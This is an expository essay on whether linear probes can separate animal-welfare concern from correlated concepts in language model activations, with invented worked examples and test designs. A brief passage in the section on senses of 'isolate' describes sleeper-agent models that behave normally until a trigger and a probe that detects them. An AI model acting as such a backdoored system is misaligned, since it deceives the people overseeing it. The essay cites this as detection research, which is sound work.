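# Whether linear probes can isolate a specific moral concept from overlapping concepts in language model activations

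## Linear probes, moral concepts and what it means to isolate one

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes some of the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and outputs a score for whether the text has a given property. Researchers use probes to audit what a model encodes and to flag inputs for closer inspection. Both uses depend on the score tracking the property the probe is named after.

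Moral concepts are hard to isolate because they usually appear alongside other concepts. A text that condemns the treatment of farm animals usually also mentions animals, describes suffering and uses words of blame, and a probe trained on such texts might detect any of these instead. Can a probe track one narrow moral concept, here mainly animal welfare, and ignore the properties that usually accompany it?

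### From a text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model has one vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In a transformer, the design behind virtually all current language models, each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. The activation at a given layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus whatever the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probes for moral content in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation.

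A twenty-token sentence thus produces 320 activations in that model, and anyone training a probe has to choose among them. The middle layers are a good first guess. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects results on sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and sycophancy, which probes mostly read best around halfway through the network (layer 15 of 28 in one case). Nobody has a settled explanation for this, since the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply only to the last layer. In practice, researchers try many layers and keep one that does well on data outside the training set. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, chosen by cross-validation, which means training on most of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating with a different part held out each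 time.

There are two common ways to choose which tokens to probe. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, use the last token, the only one whose activation can draw on the whole text. Reblitz-Richardson averages over all tokens. The choice can matter. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), averaging over the text of a task gave visibly worse predictions than using tokens near the end of the user's turn, at least in the one model where the comparison was available. Those probes predicted preferences, so it's unclear how far the result applies to moral content.

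Reblitz-Richardson's set-up is a convenient example of the training itself. For each of six kinds of moral concern there are 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, similar in length, syntax and topic. Thirty-two pairs serve for training and eight stay out of it. The probe computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the moral sentences score above a threshold and the neutral ones below it. Accuracy is then the share of held-out sentences that land on the correct side.

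The probe must be tested on held-out sentences because it has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences. With so many dimensions, some choice of w will separate the training sentences under almost any labeling, even a random one. The held-out set is also small, with only 16 sentences, so each mistake lowers accuracy by more than six percentage points.

The other common measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose that on a new kind of text, all of a probe's scores shift above the threshold. Its accuracy on a balanced test set falls to 50%, but its AUROC is still 1 if every positive scores higher than every negative.

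### Concept directions

The weights w form a vector in the same space as the activations, and the score measures how far an activation reaches along that vector. So w doubles as a concept direction, the direction in which activations move as the concept becomes more present. That is one of the two usual ways to get such a direction. The other is the difference of means, which needs no training:

v = (average activation of texts with the concept) − (average activation of texts without it)

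Researchers usually rescale v to length one and score a new text by v · h.

The two methods may produce different directions. A classifier can give more weight to features that reliably separate the examples and less to noisy ones, while a difference of means keeps every average difference between the two sets of texts, whatever caused it. The choice of the second set matters at least as much. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts sentences about care with neutral sentences, while Yu and colleagues contrast them with sentences about other moral concerns or about breaches of social convention. Both results are called care directions, but the one from the neutral contrast can easily include a general signal that a text concerns morality, much of which the other contrast removes.

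To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to right angles. In 2,048 dimensions, their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so even a value of 0.2 is roughly ten times what chance would produce. Reblitz-Richardson also uses cosine similarity to check that a direction is stable, by resampling the training pairs 200 times, retraining, and comparing each new direction with the original. An average above 0.8 counts as stable.

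All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions. The idea owes much to word vectors. Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language* that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point closest to "queen". The modern form of the idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that every concept a network uses is a direction, looks false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a concept the hypothesis doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, layer, concept and dataset.

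One of their cases shows why the exact definition of the concept matters. Researchers probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello to see whether its activations encoded the position on the board. Probes for black versus white pieces were 62 to 75% accurate. On the same model and boards, probes for "my pieces" versus "your pieces" reached 99%. A probe for animal welfare could perform poorly for the same reason, if the activations encode a closely related distinction that nobody thought to label.

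### Moral concepts and where animal welfare sits among them

Psychologists disagree about how moral concepts relate to one another in people, and two accounts of it recur in the work on language models. Moral Foundations Theory, which Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, defend, holds that people have several partly distinct kinds of moral concern. Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, give compact definitions of the five original ones:

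- care: empathy and protection, against the infliction of suffering
- fairness: justice and integrity, against deceit and exploitation
- loyalty: allegiance to one's group, against betrayal
- authority: obedience to norms and traditions, against subversion
- sanctity (or purity): respect for what people hold sacred, against its defilement

Some versions add liberty, as opposed to oppression. The theory groups care, fairness and, where it is included, liberty as concerns that protect individuals, and the remaining three as concerns that bind groups together.

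In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) argue that people condemn an act to the extent that it breaks a norm, arouses negative feeling and seems harmful. They deny that the mind has separate moral foundations. They define harm as an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient, and say people perceive it intuitively and by degrees. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) had already described this pair of agent and patient as a template that fits most moral situations.

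The main disagreement is over how to explain wrongs without an obvious victim, such as desecrating a grave. Moral Foundations Theory can classify this as a violation of sanctity without appealing to harm. Under the dyadic theory, people who condemn the act must perceive someone or something as harmed. This broad notion of perceived harm lets the theory accommodate a variety of moral values while tracing them all to it. But if perceived harm can cover any act that people condemn, the claim that harm underlies every condemnation risks being true by definition.

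The findings that Yu and colleagues summarise fit neither account in its pure form. Studies of people often recover several dimensions of moral concern, but the dimensions correlate. Brain imaging shows overlapping activity for different concerns, although the patterns within the overlap still differ. These findings don't establish how a language model arranges the same concepts, but the model learns from text written by people whose moral concerns are entangled, so some entanglement in its activations would not be surprising.

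Animal welfare isn't a separate foundation on either account. It falls largely under care, since "the infliction of suffering" doesn't restrict the sufferer to humans. It overlaps with fairness when critics of farming speak of exploitation, or when the complaint is about unequal treatment, such as laws that protect dogs from things they permit for pigs. On the dyadic account, it is ordinary harm with an animal as the patient. On both accounts, a probe would have to isolate a moral concern combined with a particular kind of victim, which is narrower than the categories psychologists use. This is harder than telling care from loyalty, because the theory predicts a boundary between those two.

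### Four texts

The following sentences will serve as running examples.

| Name | Text | Animals | Condemnation | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen cruelty | Keeping hens in cages too small to spread their wings is cruel. | yes | yes | yes |
| Hen housing | The hens in this barn sleep on perches and lay in boxes by the wall. | yes | no | no |
| Cruelty to a person | Keeping a prisoner in a cell too small to lie down in is cruel. | no | yes | no |
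| Unfair wage | Paying the night staff less than the day staff for equal work is unfair. | no | yes | no |

The last column marks the target concept, understood as moral concern about how animals fare. The columns for animals and condemnation mark correlates, which are properties that tend to occur with the target and that a probe may detect instead. Harm is another correlate, but it is harder to label. It is present in both cruelty texts, but whether it is present in the wage text depends on which of the two theories one accepts.

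### Three senses of "isolate"

In the weakest sense, a probe isolates animal welfare if the concept can be decoded, meaning that some weighted sum of the activation's values separates texts like the one on hen cruelty from texts without the concept, on examples that weren't in the probe's training data.

In a stricter sense, isolating the concept means that the probe's score responds to animal welfare and not to its correlates. Replacing the hens in the housing text with tractors, or the prisoner's cell with a neutral description of a hotel room, should not change the score. Across the four texts, the score should be high for hen cruelty and equally low for the other three. This pattern is necessary but not sufficient, because a probe that simply added one point for animals and one for condemnation would also produce it (2, 1, 1, 1). Only a text with neither property can reveal such a probe,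 which would score that text 0.

The third sense concerns the direction's effect on the model. Adding the direction to the activations while the model runs, or removing it, should change how the model treats animal welfare but not its verdicts on prisoners and wages.

High accuracy shows only that the concept can be decoded from texts like those in the test set. A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the label. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that works by word frequency. Their survey also describes a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built it by taking the difference between mean activations for two versions of a short exchange, one in which the assistant says that it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says that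 it isn't. The exchange contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the direction still picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. Their explanation was that triggered and normal inputs lie so far apart that many directions separate them. A direction can therefore work well as an alarm even though its nearly perfect score doesn't show which concept it represents.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was scattered through the data as random noise and so could not have helped the model with its task. Direct tests of use have had mixed results. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews one study in which adjusting activations using a probe improved a model's grammatical agreement on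 examples designed to test it, which suggests that the model relied on the information the probe had found. In another study, deleting properties that probes could read very well did not necessarily reduce the model's performance by much.

Lee and colleagues include part of this in their definition of a linear representation. They distinguish between a feature being linearly decodable and the model using it, and they require an intervention to show the latter. Their definition doesn't separately require that a probe's score ignore correlated concepts, so the test texts must be chosen to check for that. This can't be checked with a test set in which every text about animals is also a condemnation, however high the accuracy.

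## Why a probe trained for one concept responds to others

A probe for animal welfare may respond to suffering in general, or just to hens, for at least three reasons. The two concepts may appear together in the training texts. The model may represent them along overlapping directions, which no choice of training texts will change. Or the target may itself be a combination of broader concepts, in which case a probe can label it correctly by adding them up. A real probe probably has all three problems, but they need different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately. The numbers in the examples below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

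### Correlated labels

Suppose that the activation of a text is a sum:

h = t·a + n·b + noise

Here t is 1 if the text has the target concept and 0 otherwise, n is defined the same way for a correlated concept, and a and b are the vectors that the target and the correlate contribute. In this invented example, the target is animal welfare and the correlate is an explicit mention of suffering. "Hens have a right to spread their wings" expresses concern for animals without mentioning suffering, while a hospital report can describe suffering without mentioning an animal.

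Write p1 for the share of animal-welfare texts that mention suffering and p0 for the share of other texts that do. The noise averages out, so the mean activation is a + p1·b for the first group and p0·b for the second. The difference of means is therefore

v = a + (p1 − p0)·b

So the supposed animal-welfare direction also contains suffering, in proportion to the gap between the two frequencies. Equalising the frequencies helps, whether both are high or both are low, but collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't, because the sample size doesn't appear in the formula.

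To put numbers on this, let a and b be perpendicular and of length 1. Half of the texts concern animal welfare, 90% of those mention suffering, and 10% of the others do. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. Then v = a + 0.8b, and the four kinds of text have these average scores:

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Animal welfare, mentions suffering | 1.8 |
| Animal welfare, no suffering | 1.0 |
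| Suffering only | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 |

Without noise, a threshold of 0.9 would classify everything correctly, even though the score depends almost as much on suffering as on animal welfare. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, makes the general point with the score T + αN, where T is the target, N is the correlate and α is between 0 and 1. Every text with the target scores at least 1 and every text without it scores at most α, so the AUROC is 1, the same as for T alone.

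Noise gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(1 + 0.64), or about 0.32. When target and correlate agree, the average score is 0.9 from the threshold, or 2.8 standard deviations, and the probe classifies 99.8% of texts correctly. When they disagree, the average is only 0.1 from the threshold, about a third of a standard deviation, and the probe classifies 62% correctly. Target and correlate agree in 90% of the texts, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.998 + 0.1 × 0.62, or 96%. A researcher who tests on held-out texts from the same source will see only this overall figure.

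A better classifier reduces the problem. Fisher's linear discriminant, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines it, is the direction with the largest ratio of variation between the classes to variation within them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the solution:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The μs are the class means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes. If the activations in both classes scatter equally in all directions, w points along the difference of means. In the example, they scatter more along b than along a. The variance within a class along a is only the noise, 0.25² = 0.0625. Along b, some texts in each class mention suffering and some don't, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and brings the variance to 0.1525. Dividing each part of the mean difference by its variance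 gives 1/0.0625 = 16 for a and 0.8/0.1525 ≈ 5.2 for b, so Fisher's direction is proportional to a + 0.33b.

| Direction | All texts | Target and correlate agree | Target and correlate disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, a + 0.8b | 96.0% | 99.8% | 62% |
| Fisher's discriminant, a + 0.33b | 98.5% | 99.4% | 90% |
| a alone | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The last row shows the direction someone would choose if they knew a. It is more accurate overall than the difference of means, so the difference of means doesn't benefit here from its large suffering component. Fisher's discriminant is more accurate overall than either because it gives suffering some weight.

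If a text's activation reaches 0.45 along a, just under the halfway point of 0.5, the probability that it concerns animal welfare is about 31% on that evidence alone. If the text also clearly mentions suffering, the probability rises to 80%, because nine out of ten texts that mention suffering in this dataset concern animal welfare. The best possible classifier therefore uses a lower threshold along a when suffering is present (0.36) than when it's absent (0.64), assuming it can detect which is the case. It classifies nearly 99% of all texts correctly, but only 93% of the texts that either concern animal welfare or mention suffering but not both. On those texts, it is less accurate than a classifier that uses a alone.

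The less noise there is, the less the correlate has to offer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Fisher's direction gives b a weight of

0.8 / (1 + 0.09/σ²)

relative to a. That is 0.59 when σ is 0.5 and only 0.08 when σ is 0.1, while the difference of means keeps its 0.8 throughout. So a classifier can partly correct for correlated labels when the target is easy to read, but not when it's faint. Small datasets also weaken the correction. Researchers with few texts usually penalise large weights to avoid overfitting, and as the penalty grows, a logistic-regression probe trained on balanced classes approaches the difference of means.

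Fisher's discriminant isn't quite the best classifier here either. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of methods for finding features in language models, notes that the discriminant assumes each class follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance. But in the example, each class forms two clumps, one with suffering and one without. This doesn't matter much for the argument, since the ideal classifier also uses the correlate.

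Klein simulated the same model of an activation in 256 dimensions, with noise stronger in some directions than in others. When the target and correlate had perpendicular directions and the training data were balanced, changing only the correlate barely changed the scores. When the target and correlate agreed in 90% of the training examples, changing the correlate shifted the scores by about 0.75 of the score gap between texts with and without the target. The formula above predicts 0.8 for the difference of means. The probes Klein trained on real language models' activations also relied on correlates mainly when the training data linked them to the target.

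In the extreme case, a label is decodable only because of a correlate. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of grammatical category, which a probe may recover only because it can recover the word and most words usually belong to one category. The paper's remedy is to predict the activation from the labels instead. In the notation used here, regressing h on t and n together estimates a and b separately, even if the labels are correlated, as long as some texts have one without the other. The regression also requires labels for the correlate, so it can't help with a correlate that nobody thought of.

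### When the target alone would be enough

A probe can still respond to a correlated concept when its target is perfectly readable, even though the correlate can't improve on 100% accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for a max-margin classifier. Among all boundaries that separate the training examples, this classifier chooses the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples.

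Another invented example shows how a correlate can increase the margin. There are two coordinates, one for animal welfare and one for mentions of suffering, with positive numbers for presence and negative ones for absence. The dataset has four kinds of text:

| Text | Label | Animal welfare | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild complaint about cages, mentions suffering | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Forceful demand for animal rights, no suffering | yes | 3 | −1 |
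| Neutral note about a barn, no suffering | no | −1 | −1 |
| Hospital report about suffering | no | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies every text correctly with a margin of 1, the distance from its boundary to the closest texts, the mild complaint and the barn note. A probe that adds the two coordinates also does, and all four kinds of text lie √2, or about 1.41, from its boundary. That is the largest margin possible, so the max-margin probe gives suffering as much weight as animal welfare. A new, equally mild complaint about cages that doesn't mention suffering, at (1, −1), would land exactly on this probe's boundary, though the first probe would classify it correctly.

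The number of texts of each kind doesn't affect the positive weight that a max-margin probe gives to mentions of suffering. Suppose 90% of the animal-welfare texts are forceful demands and 90% of the others are hospital reports. Mentions of suffering are then negatively correlated with the animal-welfare label across the dataset, so the difference of means gives them a negative weight. The max-margin probe still gives them a positive weight, because it depends only on the texts near the boundary. Checking for a positive correlation between suffering and the label would therefore not reveal the problem.

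The proof by Kumar and colleagues generalises this. Tilting the best probe that uses only the target's features by a small angle θ towards another feature weakens the contribution of the target's features by a fraction of about θ²/2. If the other feature puts every one of the nearest examples on the correct side, the tilt also increases their distance from the boundary by an amount proportional to θ. For small angles, θ is much larger than θ², so the gain exceeds the loss. Examples farther from the boundary may move closer to it, but a small enough tilt keeps them outside the margin. So whenever the condition on the nearest examples holds, some tilted probe has a larger margin than the untilted one.

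The theorem needs several conditions:

- The model's activations are fixed and centred on zero.
- The target's features and the other features occupy separate coordinates.
- The target's features alone separate the training examples perfectly.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of the target-only probe, the other features also separate the two labels.

The second and third conditions deliberately make the probe's task easy. The problem comes from the last one, that the other features separate those nearest examples. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the target occupies a single coordinate, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient for a max-margin probe to use the other features.

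A probe on a language model would probably meet that condition very often, since a probe with thousands of weights can separate a few dozen texts almost regardless of their labels. But the separating direction may reflect chance features of the sample rather than suffering or any other named concept. In that case, the theorem implies that the probe will contain something besides the target, but not that it will contain the correlate a researcher is worried about.

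The theorem's assumptions also differ from ordinary practice. Most probes use logistic regression, which converges to the max-margin solution on separable data only if training continues indefinitely. Researchers stop training long before it converges and usually penalise large weights.

Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without these assumptions, training with the usual cross-entropy loss. In one, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They used only examples without negation words such as "nobody" and "never", so that the activations would carry no information about negation. They then trained probes to detect negation in those activations. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's training data, accuracy was about 50%, which is chance and supports the assumption that negation was absent. Accuracy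 rose as they strengthened the correlation, because the probe was detecting contradiction. In another experiment, the activations did contain the concept, and a probe reached about 94.5% accuracy without any correlation. Accuracy rose further when they introduced one, so the probe that was worse at isolating the concept scored higher.

Their measure of the problem compares a probe's accuracy on examples where target and correlate disagree with the accuracy of a clean probe on the same examples:

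spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / accuracy of the clean probe|

They obtain the clean probe by training on a subset in which the correlate never varies. For the first invented example, with *a* alone as the clean probe, the measure is 0.36 for the difference of means and 0.08 for Fisher's discriminant. They were more concerned with concept erasure, because the methods they examined use a probe to decide what to remove.

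### Overlapping directions

Balanced training data make p1 equal to p0, and the difference of means is then exactly a. But the score of a text along a is

a · h = t·(a · a) + n·(a · b) + noise

The second term is zero only if a and b are perpendicular. Otherwise the score also responds to the correlated concept, and in this case the training data aren't the cause.

Related moral concepts could easily overlap in this way. As an invented example, let the target be animal welfare and the correlate unfairness. Each concept adds a component for general disapproval, g, and a component of its own, s₁ or s₂. The three components are perpendicular and of length 1, and dividing by √2 gives a and b length 1 too:

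a = (g + s₁)/√2  b = (g + s₂)/√2

The cosine similarity of a and b is 0.5. A text about an unfair wage then scores 0.5 on average, compared with 0 for a neutral text and 1 for a text about hen cruelty, even though the training data contained every combination of the two concepts equally often. With the same noise as before and the best single threshold, 0.75, the difference of means correctly classifies 99.9% of texts with both concepts or neither, and 84% of texts with only one.

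Overlap and correlation add to each other. Let c be the cosine similarity of a and b, and let d = p1 − p0. Relative to the effect of the target, the effect of the correlate on a difference-of-means score is

(c + d) / (1 + cd)

If c is 0.5 and d is 0.8, this comes to 0.93. Adding unfairness to a text would then raise its animal-welfare score almost as much as adding concern for animals.

The remedy is to read the target along a direction other than a. Subtracting the part of a that lies along b gives

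w = a − c·b

which is perpendicular to b and so doesn't respond to the correlate at all. It does respond to the target, but less strongly, because the subtraction also removes part of the target's own signal. In the example, accuracy is 95.8% on all four combinations, compared with an overall 92% for the difference of means. Fisher's discriminant makes most of this correction without being told to. It subtracts 0.4b where a complete correction would subtract 0.5b, which leaves the correlate with an eighth of the target's effect and yields an overall accuracy of 96.3%. As with correlated labels, the most accurate linear probe isn't the one that ignores the correlate completely.

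Klein also simulated this case, keeping the training data balanced and increasing the overlap. For the standard probes, the correlate's effect grew by 0.83 to 0.87 times the gap between texts with and without the target, while AUROC changed by at most 0.03. Even the logistic-regression probes responded more to the correlate as the overlap grew, which Klein attributes to the high noise in the simulation. Noise has the same effect in the invented example. If its standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.25, Fisher's discriminant would subtract only 0.1b and leave the correlate with about 42% of the target's effect.

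The direction in which a concept moves activations can differ from the direction along which a probe reads it most cleanly. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes the geometry as a shear. A second feature that isn't perpendicular to the target slants the cloud of activations and the boundary between the classes, so the direction perpendicular to the boundary no longer matches the target's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the one that reads it can be almost perpendicular. This is possible only if at least some of the vectors involved can be long. If all of them have lengths near 1, the two directions must be closely aligned.

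This makes it harder to infer the relation between two concepts from the angle between their probes. In the example, animal welfare and unfairness overlap with a cosine of 0.5. The clean reading directions are a − 0.5b for animal welfare and b − 0.5a for unfairness, and their cosine is −0.5. It is negative because the concepts overlap, so each probe subtracts part of the other concept's direction. On the same model and texts, the cosine between two differences of means can therefore have the opposite sign from the cosine between two trained classifiers.

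It's also debatable whether the shared component is contamination. Disapproval is arguably part of what makes a text about hens a text about animal welfare, so a direction without it would leave out part of the concept. Removing it is still the right choice for a probe meant to distinguish animal welfare from other moral concerns, because a component they share can't help tell them apart.

### Adding up two broader concepts

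For both causes so far, we assumed that the model has a vector for the target, but it may not. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model has a vector u for whether a text is about animals and a vector m for whether it expresses moral concern, but nothing specific to animal welfare. If u and m are perpendicular and of length 1, a probe with weights u + m gives a text one point for being about animals and one for expressing moral concern. Here are its scores on three of the running examples and one new text, alongside those of an ideal probe that reads a separate animal-welfare feature.

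| Text | Animals | Moral concern | Sum of the two | Separate feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen cruelty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hen housing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruelty to a person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The tractors in this barn stand in two rows by the wall. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the additive probe classifies all four combinations correctly. Many researchers would consider a test on these combinations thorough, since it includes animals without moral concern, moral concern without animals, and neither.

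Ordinary training readily produces this probe. If the negative examples are an equal mix of the last three kinds of text, their mean activation is (u + m)/3, and the difference of means is ⅔(u + m). Other negative sets give different directions, but none is specific to animal welfare. If all the negatives are neutral texts about animals, the topic cancels and the direction is m, which detects moral concern in general. If they are all texts about cruelty to people, moral concern cancels and the direction is u, which detects animals. All three probes would be labeled "animal welfare", and all three could score very well on held-out texts from their own datasets.

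The additive probe does fail on other texts. Some have both properties but don't connect them, such as "The farm pays the woman who feeds its hens less than the men, which is unfair." This text scores 2 because it mentions animals and expresses moral concern, but the concern is for the woman. Other texts have only one property, but to an unusual degree. If the activation grows with the strength of the condemnation, a text that harshly condemns torture could score above 1.5 without mentioning an animal.

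A simple calculation can also distinguish the two columns of scores. Write s₁₁ for the average score of texts with both properties, s₁₀ for animals only, s₀₁ for moral concern only and s₀₀ for neither. The interaction is

I = s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀

The interaction contrast measures how much more the presence of animals raises the score when there is moral concern than when there isn't. It is the score when both are present, minus the score for each alone, plus the score when neither is present. This gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the additive probe and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the separate feature.

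The calculation has to use raw scores, before any threshold or conversion to probabilities. If a logistic probe turns the sum s into a probability by applying the logistic function to 4(s − 1.5), the four probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.00. Their interaction is 0.64, which comes entirely from the curve of the logistic function, because the underlying score is purely additive.

If the interaction in raw scores is reliably non-zero, it must come from the model's activations, because a linear probe only takes a weighted sum of them. The average activation for texts with both animals and moral concern then differs from what one would get by adding the two separate effects.

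An interaction doesn't show that the model has a feature for animal welfare. The effects might saturate instead of adding. In the earlier example with a shared component for disapproval, a text that condemns both a cage and a wage might contain no more disapproval than a text that condemns only one of them. Its score along a would then be 1 instead of 1.5, and the interaction would be 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5, without any feature specific to the combination. The wording of the texts can also cause an interaction. Writers who condemn the treatment of animals use words such as "slaughter" and "factory-farmed" that are rare in neutral texts about animals and in complaints about wages, and a probe that detects those words will produce a positive interaction. Even if the model does have a feature for the combination, that feature might respond whenever animals and moral concern appear in the same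 text, so it would also respond to the woman who feeds the hens.

A probe can show a positive interaction and still respond to each of the two broader concepts on its own. Suppose its average score is 3 when both concepts are present, 1 when only one is present and 0 when neither is. The interaction is 1, the same as for the ideal probe, but each concept alone still raises the score. Researchers therefore have to report the size of the interaction separately from the score's response to each broader concept.

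An interaction of zero is similarly ambiguous. The model might have a feature for animal welfare that this probe doesn't detect, so it's worth calculating the interaction on the mean activations as well as on the scores. The estimate can also be too noisy to be informative. If each of the four groups contains k texts and the scores within a group have standard deviation s, the standard error of the interaction is 2s/√k. With 16 texts per group and a standard deviation of 0.35, this is about 0.18, so an interaction of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

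### Sibling concepts and nested concepts

Care and fairness are both moral concepts, and a text can express either one, both or neither. A researcher can therefore write equal numbers of texts for all four combinations and test whether the care probe's score changes when only fairness changes.

Animal welfare is nested within moral concern, because any text that expresses moral concern for animals also expresses moral concern. One of the four combinations of the two concepts, animal welfare without moral concern, is therefore empty by definition, and collecting more data can't fill it. Texts about animal welfare that never mention suffering might be rare, but they can exist.

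Nesting sets p1 to 1 in the first derivation. The difference of means is then a + (1 − p0)·b, where b is now the vector for the broader concept and a is what animal welfare adds to it. If the negative texts are all neutral, p0 is 0 and the difference is a + b. How harmful this is depends on the relative sizes of a and b. In a last invented example, a is half as long as b and perpendicular to it, and the noise is again 0.25 per dimension. A probe trained on animal-welfare texts and neutral texts separates them with 98.7% accuracy, but it also classifies 91% of all other moral texts, such as those on prisoners or wages, as animal welfare.

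Equalizing the frequencies requires raising p0 to 1, so that every negative text expresses moral concern about something other than animal welfare. The broader concept then cancels out, and the probe's direction is a. In the example, accuracy falls to 84% because the probe can no longer use the larger of its two signals. This lower accuracy better indicates how much of the activation is specific to animal welfare.

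Nesting also removes half of the discriminant test. For siblings, a researcher can change the correlate both in texts that have the target and in texts that don't. A broader concept can be changed only in texts without the target, for example by turning a neutral text about a hotel room into a complaint about a prison cell. Taking the moral concern out of a text about animal welfare would take out the animal welfare too. This leaves s₁₀ with no texts, so the interaction between animal welfare and moral concern is undefined. The interaction in the previous example was between animals and moral concern, two broader concepts that can each occur without the other.

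Unlike some related concepts, harm overlaps with animal welfare without fully containing it. For example, a text that praises a sanctuary for giving retired hens room to roam expresses concern for their welfare without describing any harm. Researchers can therefore balance harm in the usual way, by including examples of praise as well as blame.

The topic of animals does contain animal welfare, so the target is nested in two broader concepts, animals and moral concern. Using other moral texts as negatives cancels moral concern, but if those texts are all about people, the remaining difference may be only the presence of animals. To cancel both, the negative texts must mention animals but express moral concern about something else, like the complaint about the woman who feeds the hens. The difference of means then cancels both u and m, and anything left must come from the connection between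 the concern and the animals, or from some other difference between the two sets of texts.

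## Experimental designs that tell a concept from its correlates

A probe that separates animal-welfare texts from other texts might instead be detecting animals, suffering or negative emotion, moral words, a writing style, moral disapproval of any kind, or unfairness. To test each alternative, a researcher can write two texts that differ in that feature but not in animal welfare, and check whether the probe's score changes.

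| The probe may detect | Compare this text | with this one |
|---|---|---|
| the topic of animals | The hens in this barn sleep in two rows. | The tractors in this barn stand in two rows. |
| suffering or negative emotion | The hen has a broken wing and is in pain. | The hen has a white wing and is asleep. |
| moral vocabulary | The ethics committee meets in the barn on Monday. | The finance committee meets in the barn on Monday. |
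| writing style | Free the hens! No more cages! | For the hens' sake, the author recommends that farms stop using cages. |
| general moral disapproval | Keeping a prisoner in a cell too small to lie down in is cruel. | The prisoner's cell is two metres wide and three metres long. |
| fairness | Paying the night staff less than the day staff for equal work is unfair. | The night staff and the day staff earn the same for equal work. |

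If the probe tracks animal welfare, it should give both texts in a row the same score. The score should be high in the style row, where both texts express concern for hens, and low in the other rows. Researchers have already trained a compassion probe with style controlled, so this kind of check is practical.

A probe that gives every text the same score would also pass, so researchers have to show that the score moves when the target changes. They also need many pairs per row and a limit, set in advance, on how much the score may change when the target doesn't. The limit could be a tenth of the usual score gap between texts with and without the target. The confidence interval for the average change has to lie within this limit, because a change that isn't significant may only mean the sample is too small.

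### Matched pairs

Researchers can also build training data from matched pairs, in which one text has the target concept, the other doesn't, and the two agree in topic, length, style and, where possible, vocabulary. When the probe direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, whatever the paired texts share cancels out.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built such pairs for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used 30,000 short passages from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new texts modeled on a template, one with the concept and one without. A separately prompted classifier then relabeled every text. They kept only pairs with opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah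 posts that she needs the followers to see something.

Full-size probes for ambition on Llama-3-8B reached 91% accuracy at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. But a probe on the embedding layer, averaged over all tokens, reached 87%. The embedding layer only looks up a fixed vector for each token, so the average reflects which words a text contains but not their order. Word choice alone was therefore enough for most of the accuracy. Relying on word choice is partly legitimate, since ambition usually does show in a writer's words, but the result means that the texts still differed in vocabulary after their sentence structure was matched. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that patterns subtler than sentence structure may reveal the label.

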